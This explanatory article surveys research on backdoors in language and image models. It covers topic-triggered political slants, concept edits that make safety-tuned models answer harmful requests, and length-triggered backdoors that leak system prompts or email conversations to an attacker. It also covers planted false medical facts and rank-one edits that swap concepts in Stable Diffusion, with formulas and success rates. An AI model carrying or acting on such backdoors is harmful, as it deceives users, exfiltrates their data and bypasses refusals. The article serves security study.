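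A parallel study, *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave the editing model much more help. It supplied the editor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with about 770 labelled reviews and let it run the target model, check how well each edit worked, and revise the edit. The editor still had no gradients and no instructions on which layer to change or how. The targets were three language models with between 0.8 and 3 billion weights, and the backdoor had to make them classify positive reviews as negative when a certain symbol appeared at a specific position in the prompt.

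All 18 editing sessions produced a working backdoor, with an average success rate of 99.2%. The editor had seen either film reviews or business reviews, and the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on the other type. A session took about 16 minutes and cost $1.74 on average. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following changed little on average, and the largest drop was 1.7 percentage points.

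Liu and colleagues also checked whether strings similar to the trigger activated the backdoor. After the first attempt, they often did, raising the error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst cases. After several revisions, the increase was below 4 points on the type of review the editor had seen, but about 9 to 11 points when the editor had seen business reviews and the test used film reviews. The editor needed examples and feedback to make the backdoor precise, and how precise it was partly depended on how varied the examples were.

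DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of the editors that failed on Qwen without data, where its edit succeeded only 3.5% of the time and lowered accuracy by 19 points. With labelled reviews and feedback, it succeeded in every session, and on larger models. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two studies used different tasks, triggers and targets. But it suggests that a few hundred examples and permission to run the model can make up for a weaker editor. Anyone who has downloaded a model can easily get both, so avoiding all data would help most attackers little in practice. The tasks in this study were again limited to a choice between two labels.

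Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft demonstrated a backdoor called Lazarus in larger models that act as agents. They changed fewer than ten neurons to make a model issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, while it still behaved normally in ordinary tests. The attacker needs some example sessions and write access to the weights, so Lazarus is not strictly data-free. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft had not observed any attackers using it.

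## Can a language model be backdoored without a trigger phrase?

Yes, researchers have built backdoors in language models that activate on a topic, a broad concept or the length of a conversation, so a user can set them off without typing anything unusual. Others have edited false facts into a model, so a user only has to ask about one to get a false answer. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) discusses concepts as a separate type of trigger and describes them as a natural development, because language models handle so many concepts when they write. But the less a user has to do to activate the behavior, the harder it is to tell whether it is a backdoor, a bias or an error.

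### A topic as the condition

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, described an attacker who chooses a topic and a hidden instruction, such as to describe a certain politician negatively. The altered model should answer questions on that topic as if the user had added the instruction, and answer all other questions normally:

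M′(x) = response to x + p, if x is in X\*

M′(x) = response to x, otherwise

Here x is the user's request, p is the hidden instruction, and X\* is the set of requests on the topic. A request such as "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan" activates the backdoor.

An attacker can use the hidden instruction in place of a classifier's target class, because a language model can follow the instruction to write the varied examples the attacker needs. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write requests on the topic and had another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answer them with the instruction attached. They then deleted the instruction and kept the requests and answers as training data, so the victim model has to infer the instruction from the examples.

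Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights that its developers had instruction-tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of these examples, or 1%, and trained a separate model for each topic and slant. They then asked each model 200 new questions on its topic and had ChatGPT judge the answers.

| Topic | Negative slant: negative answers before, after | Positive slant: positive answers before, after |
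|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0%, 44.5% | 82.5%, 93% |
| OpenAI | 6%, 72% | 82%, 97% |
| Abortion | 10%, 32% | 35.5%, 73% |

These rates are lower than the near-perfect ones for trigger words, partly because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for a slant. When text-davinci-003 was given the negative instruction openly, 44%, 76.5% and 34% of its answers on the three topics were negative, so the backdoor worked about as well as an open instruction to a stronger model. The share of negative answers about Biden was 40% with 52 poisoned examples and 26% with 26 examples.

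The attack also lowered the quality of answers about Biden, which GPT-4 rated 7.3 out of 10 before the attack and 5.3 after it. The score on general requests hardly changed. After reading some of the slanted answers, Yan and colleagues concluded that people would find the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

They also tried to make Alpaca insert a harmless line of code whenever it wrote Python. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to 164 Python problems and in 3% of answers about Java. The clean model inserted the line only 6.1% of the time when the user openly asked for it, so the poisoned examples taught the model something it rarely did on request.

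### Which slants are easier to plant?

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) considered a different attacker, the company that builds the model. That company can poison any amount of the training data, so they varied the poisoned share from 5% to 100%. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on the same three topics and had another language model rate how negative its answers were, from 0 to 1. Before any attack, the score was 0.13.

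For negative slants, Virtual Prompt Injection raised the average score to 0.37, or to 0.48 when each training answer combined a normal response with a slanted one. Two attacks that used trigger words averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. For positive slants, the best score was only 0.10. Das and colleagues conclude that negative slants are easier to plant and that semantic triggers are generally better at planting them.

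The rating scale probably exaggerates the difference between positive and negative slants. It measures only negativity, and zero covers everything from neutral to enthusiastic, so an answer that changed from balanced to glowing might not change the score at all. The score could rise by 0.87 but fall by only 0.13. Das and colleagues offer another explanation, that the positive training answers may have been harder to learn. Llama 2 predicted them less well than the negative ones, with perplexities of 6.1 to 7.5 compared with 5.4 to 6.0.

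Yan and colleagues' results suggest that how far an attack can shift a model's sentiment depends on where that sentiment starts. On abortion, where the clean model was positive only about a third of the time, steering it toward positive responses shifted sentiment by 37.5 percentage points, while steering it toward negative ones shifted it by 22. An attacker who wants a model to praise a product it currently describes neutrally would presumably have plenty of room to shift its sentiment.

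The advantage of semantic triggers is also uncertain. Virtual Prompt Injection used training answers written by GPT-4, whereas the other attacks used Llama 2's own. When Das and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on its own slanted answers, with the topic as the trigger, the average was 0.21, about the same as for the trigger words. Better training answers could therefore explain much of the difference, as Das and colleagues suggest.

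The highest negativity score in the study, 0.61, is misleading for another reason. It came from a model altered with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers while using an untouched copy as a reference. After the attack, the model answered 21% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, down from 46%. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. Most of the other altered models scored within five points of the original on the test.

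Das and colleagues also did not measure whether the slant stayed on its topic. A model that had become hostile about everything could score high for negativity and still pass a multiple-choice test. This matters most when all the training data is poisoned, because the model sees no ordinary answers on other subjects. Fine-tuning on Llama 2's own answers worked best in that case. The score for OpenAI was 0.58, but no higher than 0.17 when at least half the data was clean.

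### A concept as the condition

Training on a topic requires at least dozens of examples, if not hundreds. *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses model editing, which needs little data or computation. Its backdoors respond to broad concepts such as "computer science" or "ancient civilizations". No single word appears in every text about computer science, so the attacker has to find how the model represents the concept internally.

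At each layer, the model holds a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space. A simple way to find the direction is to run the model on texts about the concept and on other texts, and subtract one average vector from the other:

u = average(texts on the concept) − average(other texts)

The score of a new text with vector h is h · u / ‖u‖, which measures how far h extends in the direction of u. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for computer science and (0, 1) for everything else. The difference u is (3, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A question about sorting algorithms with vector (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, and a soup recipe with vector (0.2, 3) scores 0.2. The second number may represent something unrelated, such as how formal the text is.

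The edit then works much like editing a single fact, except that the key is the direction of a whole concept. Edits also affect similar keys, which causes errors when someone edits one fact but is useful here because every text on the concept points partly in that direction. This also makes the boundary imprecise, since a text about mathematics may score almost as high as one about computer science.

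Grimes and colleagues tested eight concepts on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, all trained to refuse harmful requests. When the concept was present, the edited models answered harmful questions they would otherwise have refused. They report that editing was about as effective as in earlier work that linked single words to fixed outputs.

This backdoor activates only when a user makes a request that involves the concept and would normally be refused. A student asking an ordinary question about sorting algorithms would notice nothing, so the person who activates it is probably the attacker or someone the attacker has told. The planted behaviour is also fairly simple, because the models could presumably already produce the harmful answers and the edit only had to stop them from refusing. It is less clear that an edit this small could make a model subtly promote one company's products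 whenever a concept came up.

### The length of the conversation

A backdoor can also depend on the length of the input rather than its content. Most language models process all the tokens of an input in parallel, so they need a separate signal for each token's position to distinguish "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". This signal also reveals how long the input is. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) created such a backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* by adding training examples that paired long inputs with the attacker's output.

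The task was to sort news into four categories, and a clean model already put about a quarter of the long articles in the target category. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average, though results varied considerably between runs. The success rate approached 100% when about 5% of the training data was poisoned. In the main tests, four models with roughly 4 to 7 billion weights all learned the condition and lost little accuracy on shorter texts.

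To check that the models were responding to position, Wen and colleagues gave one of them short articles and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the share of articles the model assigned to the target category from 24% to 82%, and tripling it raised the share to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens and not to particular words.

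In another experiment, the backdoor made a model output its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. The threshold was 64 tokens, but the boundary was gradual. The model output the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67. The test prompts were not in the training data, so the model had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given.

The most worrying test used ordinary conversations with a model that could request actions such as sending an email. The backdoor was meant to make the model request an email sending the conversation so far to the attacker. This happened in 1 of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 24 of 32 that had reached at least 700, though Wen and colleagues checked only the first 30 tokens of the copied conversation. A user could therefore trigger the backdoor just by continuing to talk, but the email would be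 sent only if the surrounding software carried out such requests without asking.

Length is an unusual condition because many conversations meet it. Seven hundred tokens is about 500 words, so a tester who has a few conversations that long will probably see the strange request.

The study also tested whether clean examples that happen to meet the condition weaken the backdoor, a question the poisoning experiments with fixed phrases left open. Wen and colleagues added up to 100 long examples with correct answers. The success rate fell only to 94.9% when any length above a threshold triggered the backdoor, but to 78.1% when only one exact length did. A backdoor with a broad condition may therefore survive some clean examples that contradict the attacker's, but the result doesn't show whether it would survive thousands, as there would be for a common topic in a large training set.

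The backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt partly survived retraining. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the unrelated news task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, which would be enough for an attacker who can try several times. The model classified news almost as accurately as a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so the backdoor could not be detected from its accuracy.

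### A false fact with no further condition

An edited fact does not depend on a trigger word or on input length. In *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J. According to the AI Incident Database's *Problème 3206*, a press report in French, the model named Yuri Gagarin when asked who first landed on the Moon, and otherwise mostly behaved normally.

Han and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted incorrect biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts. They report that the false information spread into the model's other output, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A patient or doctor would activate the falsehood by asking an ordinary question about the treatment.

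*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes manipulated models that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models could also give plausible justifications for wrong conclusions, which makes the errors hard for non-experts to spot.

### Is a planted falsehood a backdoor?

The argument against calling the edited GPT-J backdoored is that its error doesn't seem to be hidden behind a condition. A model with a trigger word gives two answers to the same question, the correct one without the word and the attacker's with it. The edited GPT-J gives only one answer to the question about the Moon, and anyone who asks can see that it is wrong. If every planted error counted as a backdoor, the term would also cover propaganda that someone put on the web in the hope that a model would learn it. Yan and colleagues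 say that even their own attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", because the trigger is the main subject of the request.

The falsehood does, however, fit Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition. The activating inputs are questions about the first person on the Moon, which are a tiny part of what people ask, and the attacker's output is "Gagarin". The behaviour is also hidden in practice, because a general test is unlikely to include that question. According to the AI Incident Database, Huynh told a reporter that the edited model was "essentially the same as the original model, modulo the moon landing fact". He was playing down the harm, but a similar description could apply to many backdoored models.

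The Alice example supports the broader use of the word. The altered network always identifies Alice as "Candy", whatever else is in the photograph, so there is no second answer there either. The main difference is that Alice benefits from the network's error, whereas the error about the Moon deceives the person who asks. But that difference is in how the attacker uses the flaw, and the same edit could serve either purpose.

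It therefore seems reasonable to call a planted falsehood a backdoor, and its subject a semantic trigger, if the falsehood is narrow enough to escape ordinary testing. A slant that affects every answer is better described as a bias, even if someone planted it. The distinction matters in testing because a correct answer to a question about the Moon lets the tester rule out a simple false belief about that fact, but not a backdoor that changes the answer when some other condition holds.

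### Telling a planted slant from a learned one

A model can also acquire a slant or a false belief from ordinary data, without any attacker. Before the attack, 82.5% of Alpaca's answers about Biden were positive, and 10% of its answers about abortion were negative. The answers alone don't show where such a tendency came from, because an attacker's examples and one-sided web pages can have the same effect on the weights.

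The best evidence of a planted slant is a comparison with the model from before the suspected attack. When Yan and colleagues planted a negative slant on abortion, the share of negative answers to 200 questions rose from 10% to 32%, far more than chance would explain. Someone with only the altered model would see 32% and could not tell whether that was unusual. Comparing it with a different clean model could mislead, since text-davinci-003 was positive about Biden 86.5% of the time without any attack, close to the 93% for the model with a planted positive slant.

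A clear difference between two versions shows only that something changed during fine-tuning, and the developer may have used one-sided data by accident. If the training examples are available, the developer can remove the suspicious ones, train again and see whether the slant disappears. Yan and colleagues ran a related check by adding the same requests about Biden with normal answers. Only 0.5% of the model's answers were then negative, so the slanted answers had caused the shift, not the extra requests about Biden. These checks can identify the examples responsible, but establishing whether someone planted them deliberately requires knowing who supplied them and why.

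The behaviour itself sometimes suggests that it was planted. A model that keeps inserting an unrelated line into Python code probably didn't learn to do so from ordinary programs. A slant that affects one politician but not similar ones is weaker evidence, because news coverage also differs between politicians. Opinions are the hardest to judge, since there may be no agreed correct answer to compare them with.

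### How close is this to the proposed extension?

Wang and colleagues proposed attacking a finished language model without an explicit trigger or its training data. Das and colleagues have largely done this for free text, although they were studying dishonest model builders. They started from a finished chat model and used a topic as the trigger. Two of their attacks trained only on data derived from the original model, so those two are data-free in the loose sense. DPO also keeps an untouched copy of the model as a reference, much like the distillation in Wang and colleagues' attack, but this does not reliably prevent forgetting, as the model that scored below chance shows.

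Their experiments don't show that the slant stays on its topic, but Yan and colleagues tested this by asking about other subjects and report little effect. The attacker in Yan and colleagues' study adds examples to someone else's instruction-tuning data, but a person who had downloaded a model could run the same training. Together, the two studies make it likely that an attacker could plant a fairly precise slant in an open-weight model with a few hundred examples written by another language model.

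None of these attacks plants a topic-dependent behaviour using only the model's weights. Grimes and colleagues come closest by editing a trained model, but they still need texts to locate the concept. An attacker could have ChatGPT write these texts.

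## Can text-to-image models be backdoored without data or a trigger?

An attacker can backdoor a text-to-image model in under a minute without any training data, and the activating word can be as ordinary as "dog". This attack is trigger-free in the looser sense that the prompt needs nothing unusual, although the word still acts as a semantic trigger. Other attacks change images regardless of the prompt, but they need poisoned training data. Most of the evidence comes from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022 and 2023. The evidence is also inconsistent, with different studies reporting success rates from 0% to 100% for one data-free method.

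### Three places for a backdoor

Rickrolling the Artist, an attack from 2023, alters only the text encoder. According to Li and colleagues' *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, its triggers are characters that look like ordinary letters. The attacker trains the encoder so that a prompt containing such a character produces the vectors of a different prompt, or of the same prompt with a style added. This training requires many captions but no pictures. Lin and colleagues used the attack to replace dogs with cats, which took 25,600 samples and about five minutes. In their tests, it drew a cat almost every time but lost most of the other details in the prompt.

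BadT2I, also from 2023, trains the denoising network instead. Lin and colleagues used only 500 poisoned samples, but training took 3.9 hours, and GPT-4o found a cat in just 40% of the pictures that should have contained one. A BadT2I backdoor that only pasted a small image into a corner took seven hours to train, but it succeeded 99.6% of the time and preserved about 90% of the prompt's other details.

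A small personalisation file can also contain a backdoor. Users often teach a model a new subject, such as their own dog, from a few photographs, and then share the result. In 2024, researchers turned this procedure into an attack by linking the photographs to a trigger. Lin and colleagues tried two versions with six samples each. Training only the vector of a single word made the model draw the attacker's cat 89% of the time and left ordinary pictures almost unchanged. DreamBooth, which changes far more weights, succeeded 51% of the time and visibly altered ordinary pictures. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) hides the backdoor in a LoRA file and leaves the base model's weights alone. A user could therefore check a clean base model carefully and still add a backdoor later by loading a LoRA file for a new drawing style.

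### Making one phrase stand for another

All of these attacks require training and at least a few examples. EvilEdit (2024) needs neither. It edits the cross-attention layers of the denoising network with the same kind of rank-one edit that can make a language model say the Space Needle is in Paris. It changes the matrices that compute keys and values so that the vector for one phrase produces the keys and values of another.

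Let W be one of the original matrices and W′ its replacement. Let c be the text encoder's vector for the trigger phrase, such as "dog", and t the vector for the target, such as "cat". The objective, as Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *REDEditing*, describe it, is to make this sum as small as possible:

‖W′c − Wt‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term is small when the new matrix gives "dog" the output that the old matrix gave "cat". Many matrices satisfy this condition, but most of them would ruin the model's other pictures. The second term therefore penalises every change to the weights, so other prompts keep roughly the same keys and values. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

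This is a least-squares problem, so the attacker can compute the answer in one step. For a single trigger vector, it simplifies to

W′ = W + W(t − c)cᵀ / (‖c‖² + λ)

As with an edited fact, the outputs for similar words change too. The output for a token with vector x shifts by W(t − c), the full difference between the outputs for "cat" and "dog", multiplied by c·x / (‖c‖² + λ). If all vectors have length 1 and λ is 0.25, the output for "dog" moves 80% of the way to the output for "cat". If the vector for "puppy" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the one for "dog", the output for "puppy" shifts by 40% of the same difference.

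A larger λ shrinks both shifts in the same proportion. The second term can thus reduce the damage to "puppy" only by weakening the attack on "dog". To protect particular prompts, the attacker has to list them and add a term that compares their old and new outputs:

Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖²

where p runs over the vectors of the listed prompts.

EvilEdit is strictly data-free because the attacker supplies only the two phrases. The target has to be something the model can already generate.

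### Later editing methods

Guo and colleagues argue that EvilEdit fails because it edits a concept in isolation. If an attacker edits "cat" to mean "zebra" and a user asks for a man feeding a cat, the edited model may draw a zebra in a scene that only makes sense for a cat. Their method, REDEditing, changes the same matrices but also transfers related facts. A language model lists up to 20 pairs of matching attributes, such as cats eating fish and zebras eating grass, and the edit maps each attribute of the cat to its counterpart. REDEditing also includes a term that preserves the model's behavior on chosen prompts, which can be just the target concept, so that a user who asks for a zebra still gets one.

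Guo and colleagues tested both attacks by replacing cats with zebras in Stable Diffusion 2.1. REDEditing succeeded 91.3% of the time and EvilEdit 82.0%. They measured the damage to ordinary pictures by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and where lower is better. The original model scored 19.5, REDEditing 25.3 and EvilEdit 45.5, so REDEditing did much less damage than EvilEdit. Guo and colleagues write that REDEditing's score differs from the original model's by less than 1.3%, but by their own figures it is 30% higher.

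*TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) edits the text encoder instead. The denoising network uses the encoder's output in every cross-attention layer at every step, so one change to the encoder affects them all. TWIST changes a single matrix in one feed-forward layer. The internal vector for a trigger word such as "dog" depends on the surrounding words, so TWIST averages it over several short phrases. It then searches for an adjustment that brings the encoder's final output for "dog" close to the original encoder's output for "cat", and writes this adjustment into the matrix as a rank-one change.

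The search uses gradients only to find one vector, so TWIST is training-free in the same way as the methods for editing facts in language models. The attacker needs a clean copy of the encoder and a few phrases, but no pictures or captions from any dataset. The edit took 25 seconds and changed about 2.4 million weights, an eighth as many as EvilEdit does. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average across several swaps, and the FID on ordinary prompts rose only from 23.8 to 24.2. An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. With five in the same encoder, the success rate was 91.6%.

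Li and colleagues also tested adding a LoRA file from a public site to the backdoored model. Across five files unrelated to dogs, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time on average. Across five files about dogs, the average fell to 64%, and one file stopped the backdoor completely. A user who customises the model is therefore likely to keep the backdoor unless the new file retrains the concept the attacker chose.

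Li and colleagues also describe backdoors that are harder to notice than swapped animals. A model with an edited encoder might draw one company's product whenever someone asks for "a cola", or always draw a Christian cross when someone asks for a religious symbol. They support these uses with sample pictures, but they measured success rates on swaps between visibly different things. It is probably harder to judge whether the backdoor worked when the clean model sometimes draws the same brand anyway.

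*Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents EDT, an attack it describes as training-free and data-free. EDT leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small lookup table, or codebook, after the part of the model that encodes an input picture. The table stores the encoding of a trigger patch, the patch's position and the encoding of a target picture. When the patch appears in that position, the table replaces the encoding of the whole input with that of the target.

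EDT uses an explicit trigger, which is placed in an input picture rather than a prompt. It was tested on a version of Stable Diffusion that generates variations of an input picture. The main results for this generator are sample pictures and a plot in which the outputs from triggered inputs overlap with the target class, but they don't include a success rate. On image classifiers, EDT succeeded every time. Using a white patch as the trigger lowered one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 80.3% to 79.1%, because some ordinary photographs already have a white corner, while a grey patch left accuracy unchanged. EDT also adds a component that an owner would see when comparing the model's layout with the published design, which makes it easier to spot than a change to existing weights.

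| Method | Part changed | What the attacker supplies | Generators tested | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | Two phrases | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL | 0% to 100%, depending on the study |
| REDEditing | Cross-attention matrices | Two concepts and pairs of related attributes | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL | 84.6% to 91.5% |
| TWIST | One matrix in the text encoder | Two concepts and a few short phrases | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL, FLUX.1 | 95% to 100% for dogs to cats |
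| EDT | An added lookup table | A patch and a target picture | Stable Diffusion Image Variations | Sample pictures only |

### One attack, four success rates

The figures for EvilEdit are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues report an average of 12.75%, and 0% for replacing dogs with cats in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the same swap in the same model, Lin and colleagues measured 37.1% with an image classifier and 61.1% with GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues report 82% for replacing cats with zebras. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

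Different swaps and judges explain part of this, but they can't easily explain the gap between 0% and 37.1%, because both studies used the same swap and a similar classifier. The classifier's narrow labels probably aren't the cause either, since TWIST and a personalisation attack scored 100% on the same test. The studies may have used different trigger phrases or prompts, or one of them may not have reproduced EvilEdit correctly.

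They also disagree about the damage to ordinary pictures. Guo and colleagues found that EvilEdit raised the FID by 26 points, while Li and colleagues found an increase of only 0.06. A failed edit could explain a low success rate and almost no damage, but Chen and colleagues report full success with no increase in FID.

All three papers that propose a new attack rank their own method first or joint first for success. *TWIST*'s abstract claims a 78% improvement over a leading method from 2024, which is the difference between 91% and EvilEdit's 12.75%. If EvilEdit's true rate were 82%, the lead would be nine percentage points. Together, the studies are good evidence that data-free editing works on these models, but they don't show which method works best or how reliably an attacker could repeat the result.

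### Responding to the meaning of a prompt

In the editing attacks above, a particular word or phrase activates the backdoor. Chen and colleagues designed SemBD to respond to a scene instead, however the user words it. The scene is defined by a subject, an action, an object and a setting. In one of their examples, it is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" should activate the backdoor, while a prompt for a cat asleep in a garden should not.

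SemBD changes the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit. Leaving out the constants that weight keys and values, its objective for one matrix is

Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − Wt‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖W′rⱼ − Wrⱼ‖²

The vectors cᵢ come from 11 prompts that describe the same scene in different words. The vector t comes from a prompt for the picture the attacker wants, and the vectors rⱼ come from fragments of the 11 prompts that leave out part of the scene. The first sum links every wording to the same target, and the second preserves the original output for incomplete scenes. The attacker minimises the objective by gradient training, using an unmodified copy of the model to produce the outputs to match.

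This can work because the text encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. If two prompts have nearly the same vectors, multiplying them by the same matrix gives nearly the same keys and values, so an edit that redirects one prompt also redirects the other. The effect should weaken as prompts become less similar in meaning to the scene. The attacker can only partly control how quickly it weakens, which also depends on the encoder.

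Chen and colleagues tested SemBD on 100 new prompts that GPT-5 wrote to describe the same scene, and it succeeded on all of them. Across five pairs of scenes and targets, its success rate averaged 99.9% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% in Stable Diffusion XL. The attack doesn't require a strange word in the prompt, so it is trigger-free in the looser sense, but it still has a semantic trigger.

The precision of that trigger is less clear. Without the second sum, incomplete scenes activated the backdoor about 80% of the time. Adding the second sum reduced the rate to 3.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7% in Stable Diffusion XL. These low rates were apparently measured on the kind of fragments that the training had protected. The table shows that new prompts with one element missing activated the backdoor more often.

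| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Setting missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Similar scene | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the larger model, more than a third of the prompts without the subject still activated the backdoor, so a user who asked for a different subject chasing a butterfly might accidentally get the attacker's picture. SemBD also altered ordinary pictures more than EvilEdit did in the same study, scoring 0.33 to EvilEdit's 0.19 on a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical.

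A backdoor activated by such a narrow scene would affect few users, because few people ask for a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. It suits an attacker who plans to activate the backdoor personally, for instance to get a forbidden picture past a filter that checks prompts. An attacker who wants to advertise would reach far more people with a single common word, such as "dog".

Of these attacks, SemBD is the closest to the extension that Wang and colleagues proposed for their classifier attack. It alters a finished model, uses an untouched copy to preserve the model's other behaviour, and needs neither an explicit trigger nor the victim's training data. The attacker's only data is a few sentences that anyone can write, so the attack is data-free in the loose sense. It isn't training-free, because it takes hundreds of training steps.

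### Poisoned pictures and untouched prompts

Nightshade, published in 2024, corrupts a concept by poisoning the data that someone else uses to train a model. The poisoned pictures look normal and match their captions, but small changes to their pixels make the model detect the features of something else. A model trained on dog pictures altered this way may draw a cat when asked for a dog. The concept's name is the semantic trigger, so every user who writes it activates the attack.

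Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, tested a cruder version of the attack using 100 plainly mislabelled samples from a public collection of pet photographs. This version needs little data, but the attacker has to influence the training set. Someone who has only a finished model could fine-tune it on the same pictures, which would make the attack data-free in the loose sense. But they would have little reason to, because editing the weights directly produces the same kind of swap without any pictures.

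Silent Branding, a poisoning attack from 2025, uses no semantic trigger. The attacker adds a logo to training pictures, and a model trained on them draws the logo in response to prompts that don't mention it. This comes closest to the literal meaning of trigger-free, but it still requires somebody to train a model on the poisoned pictures.

Well-known logos appear in many ordinary photographs, so even a clean model may sometimes draw them. A tester would have to compare how often the logo appears before and after the suspected attack, as with a planted opinion in a language model. A logo that can appear in any picture, like a slant that affects every answer, is better described as a planted bias than as a backdoor.

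### Damage to prompts without the trigger

An attack can also change pictures that the attacker never meant to change. Chen and Zhu used the Rickrolling attack to plant a backdoor in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a trigger meant to turn pictures black and white. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the altered model drew the cat in colour.

To see how far this went, they wrote 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures in various words and 120 matching prompts with neutral words such as "photo". They measured the drift of each prompt as

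drift(x) = 1 − cos(f(x), f′(x))

where f(x) is the clean encoder's vector for prompt x and f′(x) the altered encoder's. The drift is 0 if the vector still points in the same direction. On average, it was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. When the target was a blurry style instead, the ratio was 3.2, and when it was a dog, 1.5.

They also checked whether the pictures still matched their prompts, using a clean copy of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. The scores for black-and-white prompts fell significantly more than those for neutral prompts (p < 0.001), in the worst cases by 0.10, or about a third. The dog target showed no significant difference (p = 0.83).

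Chen and Zhu's figures give little support to their claim that the dog attack still caused serious failures for a few prompts. At the worst 5% of prompts, the score fell by 0.026 for prompts about dogs and 0.023 for the others. At the worst 1%, the other prompts did slightly worse than those about dogs.

They explain the drift geometrically. The attack pulls triggered prompts towards the target's region in the space of vectors, while another part of the objective keeps ordinary prompts where they are. This distorts the space most around the target, where small differences between prompts now cause large differences in drift. The explanation seems plausible and fits with the limits of distillation, which mainly protects the kinds of prompts it samples. If few of the sampled captions mention black-and-white photographs, little prevents prompts about them from drifting. Styles may be affected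 more than objects because a style can apply to almost any subject, but testing two styles and one object isn't enough to be sure.

The usual tests can easily miss the damage because they average over thousands of captions on all sorts of subjects. If one caption in 200 asks for a black-and-white picture and the score for those captions falls by 0.10, the overall average falls by only 0.0005. But users can notice the damage even if nobody ever activates the backdoor. A photographer who keeps asking for black-and-white portraits and getting colour would soon know that something was wrong. A backdoor may therefore be less well hidden than excellent average scores suggest.

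The size of the effect also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. When Chen and Zhu trained only the vector of a single new token and froze the rest of the encoder, the scores for black-and-white and neutral prompts barely changed. They did not test edits like TWIST, which change few weights. That might limit the drift, but the formula for a rank-one edit predicts some spillover to similar words. TWIST's small rise in FID can't rule out this spillover, because FID is an average over ordinary captions.

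Chen and Zhu use "trigger-free" in yet another sense, to describe this damage. They mean a side effect on prompts that don't contain the trigger, not an attack that works without one. The attacker doesn't choose what the damaged pictures look like and gains nothing from them.

### Do the results carry over to newer generators?

Nearly all of these studies use Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and most also use Stable Diffusion XL (2023). Both models have a U-Net, a denoising network built mainly from convolutional layers, with separate cross-attention layers for the prompt. Many later generators instead use a diffusion transformer, which consists mostly of attention layers like those in a language model.

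Li and colleagues tested TWIST on FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer from 2024 with a different kind of text encoder. Replacing dogs with cats succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 98% to 100% on the four versions of Stable Diffusion. The FID rose by 3.3 points on FLUX.1 but by no more than 1.1 on the others, so the edit seems to have harmed ordinary pictures more on FLUX.1. These results come from only one swap, so it is hard to say whether they would hold for other swaps.

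EvilEdit, REDEditing and SemBD all edit cross-attention matrices. They would need at least some redesign to work on FLUX.1, where text and image vectors pass through shared attention layers. An attack on the text encoder should be easier to transfer, because almost any text-to-image model has to turn the prompt into vectors.

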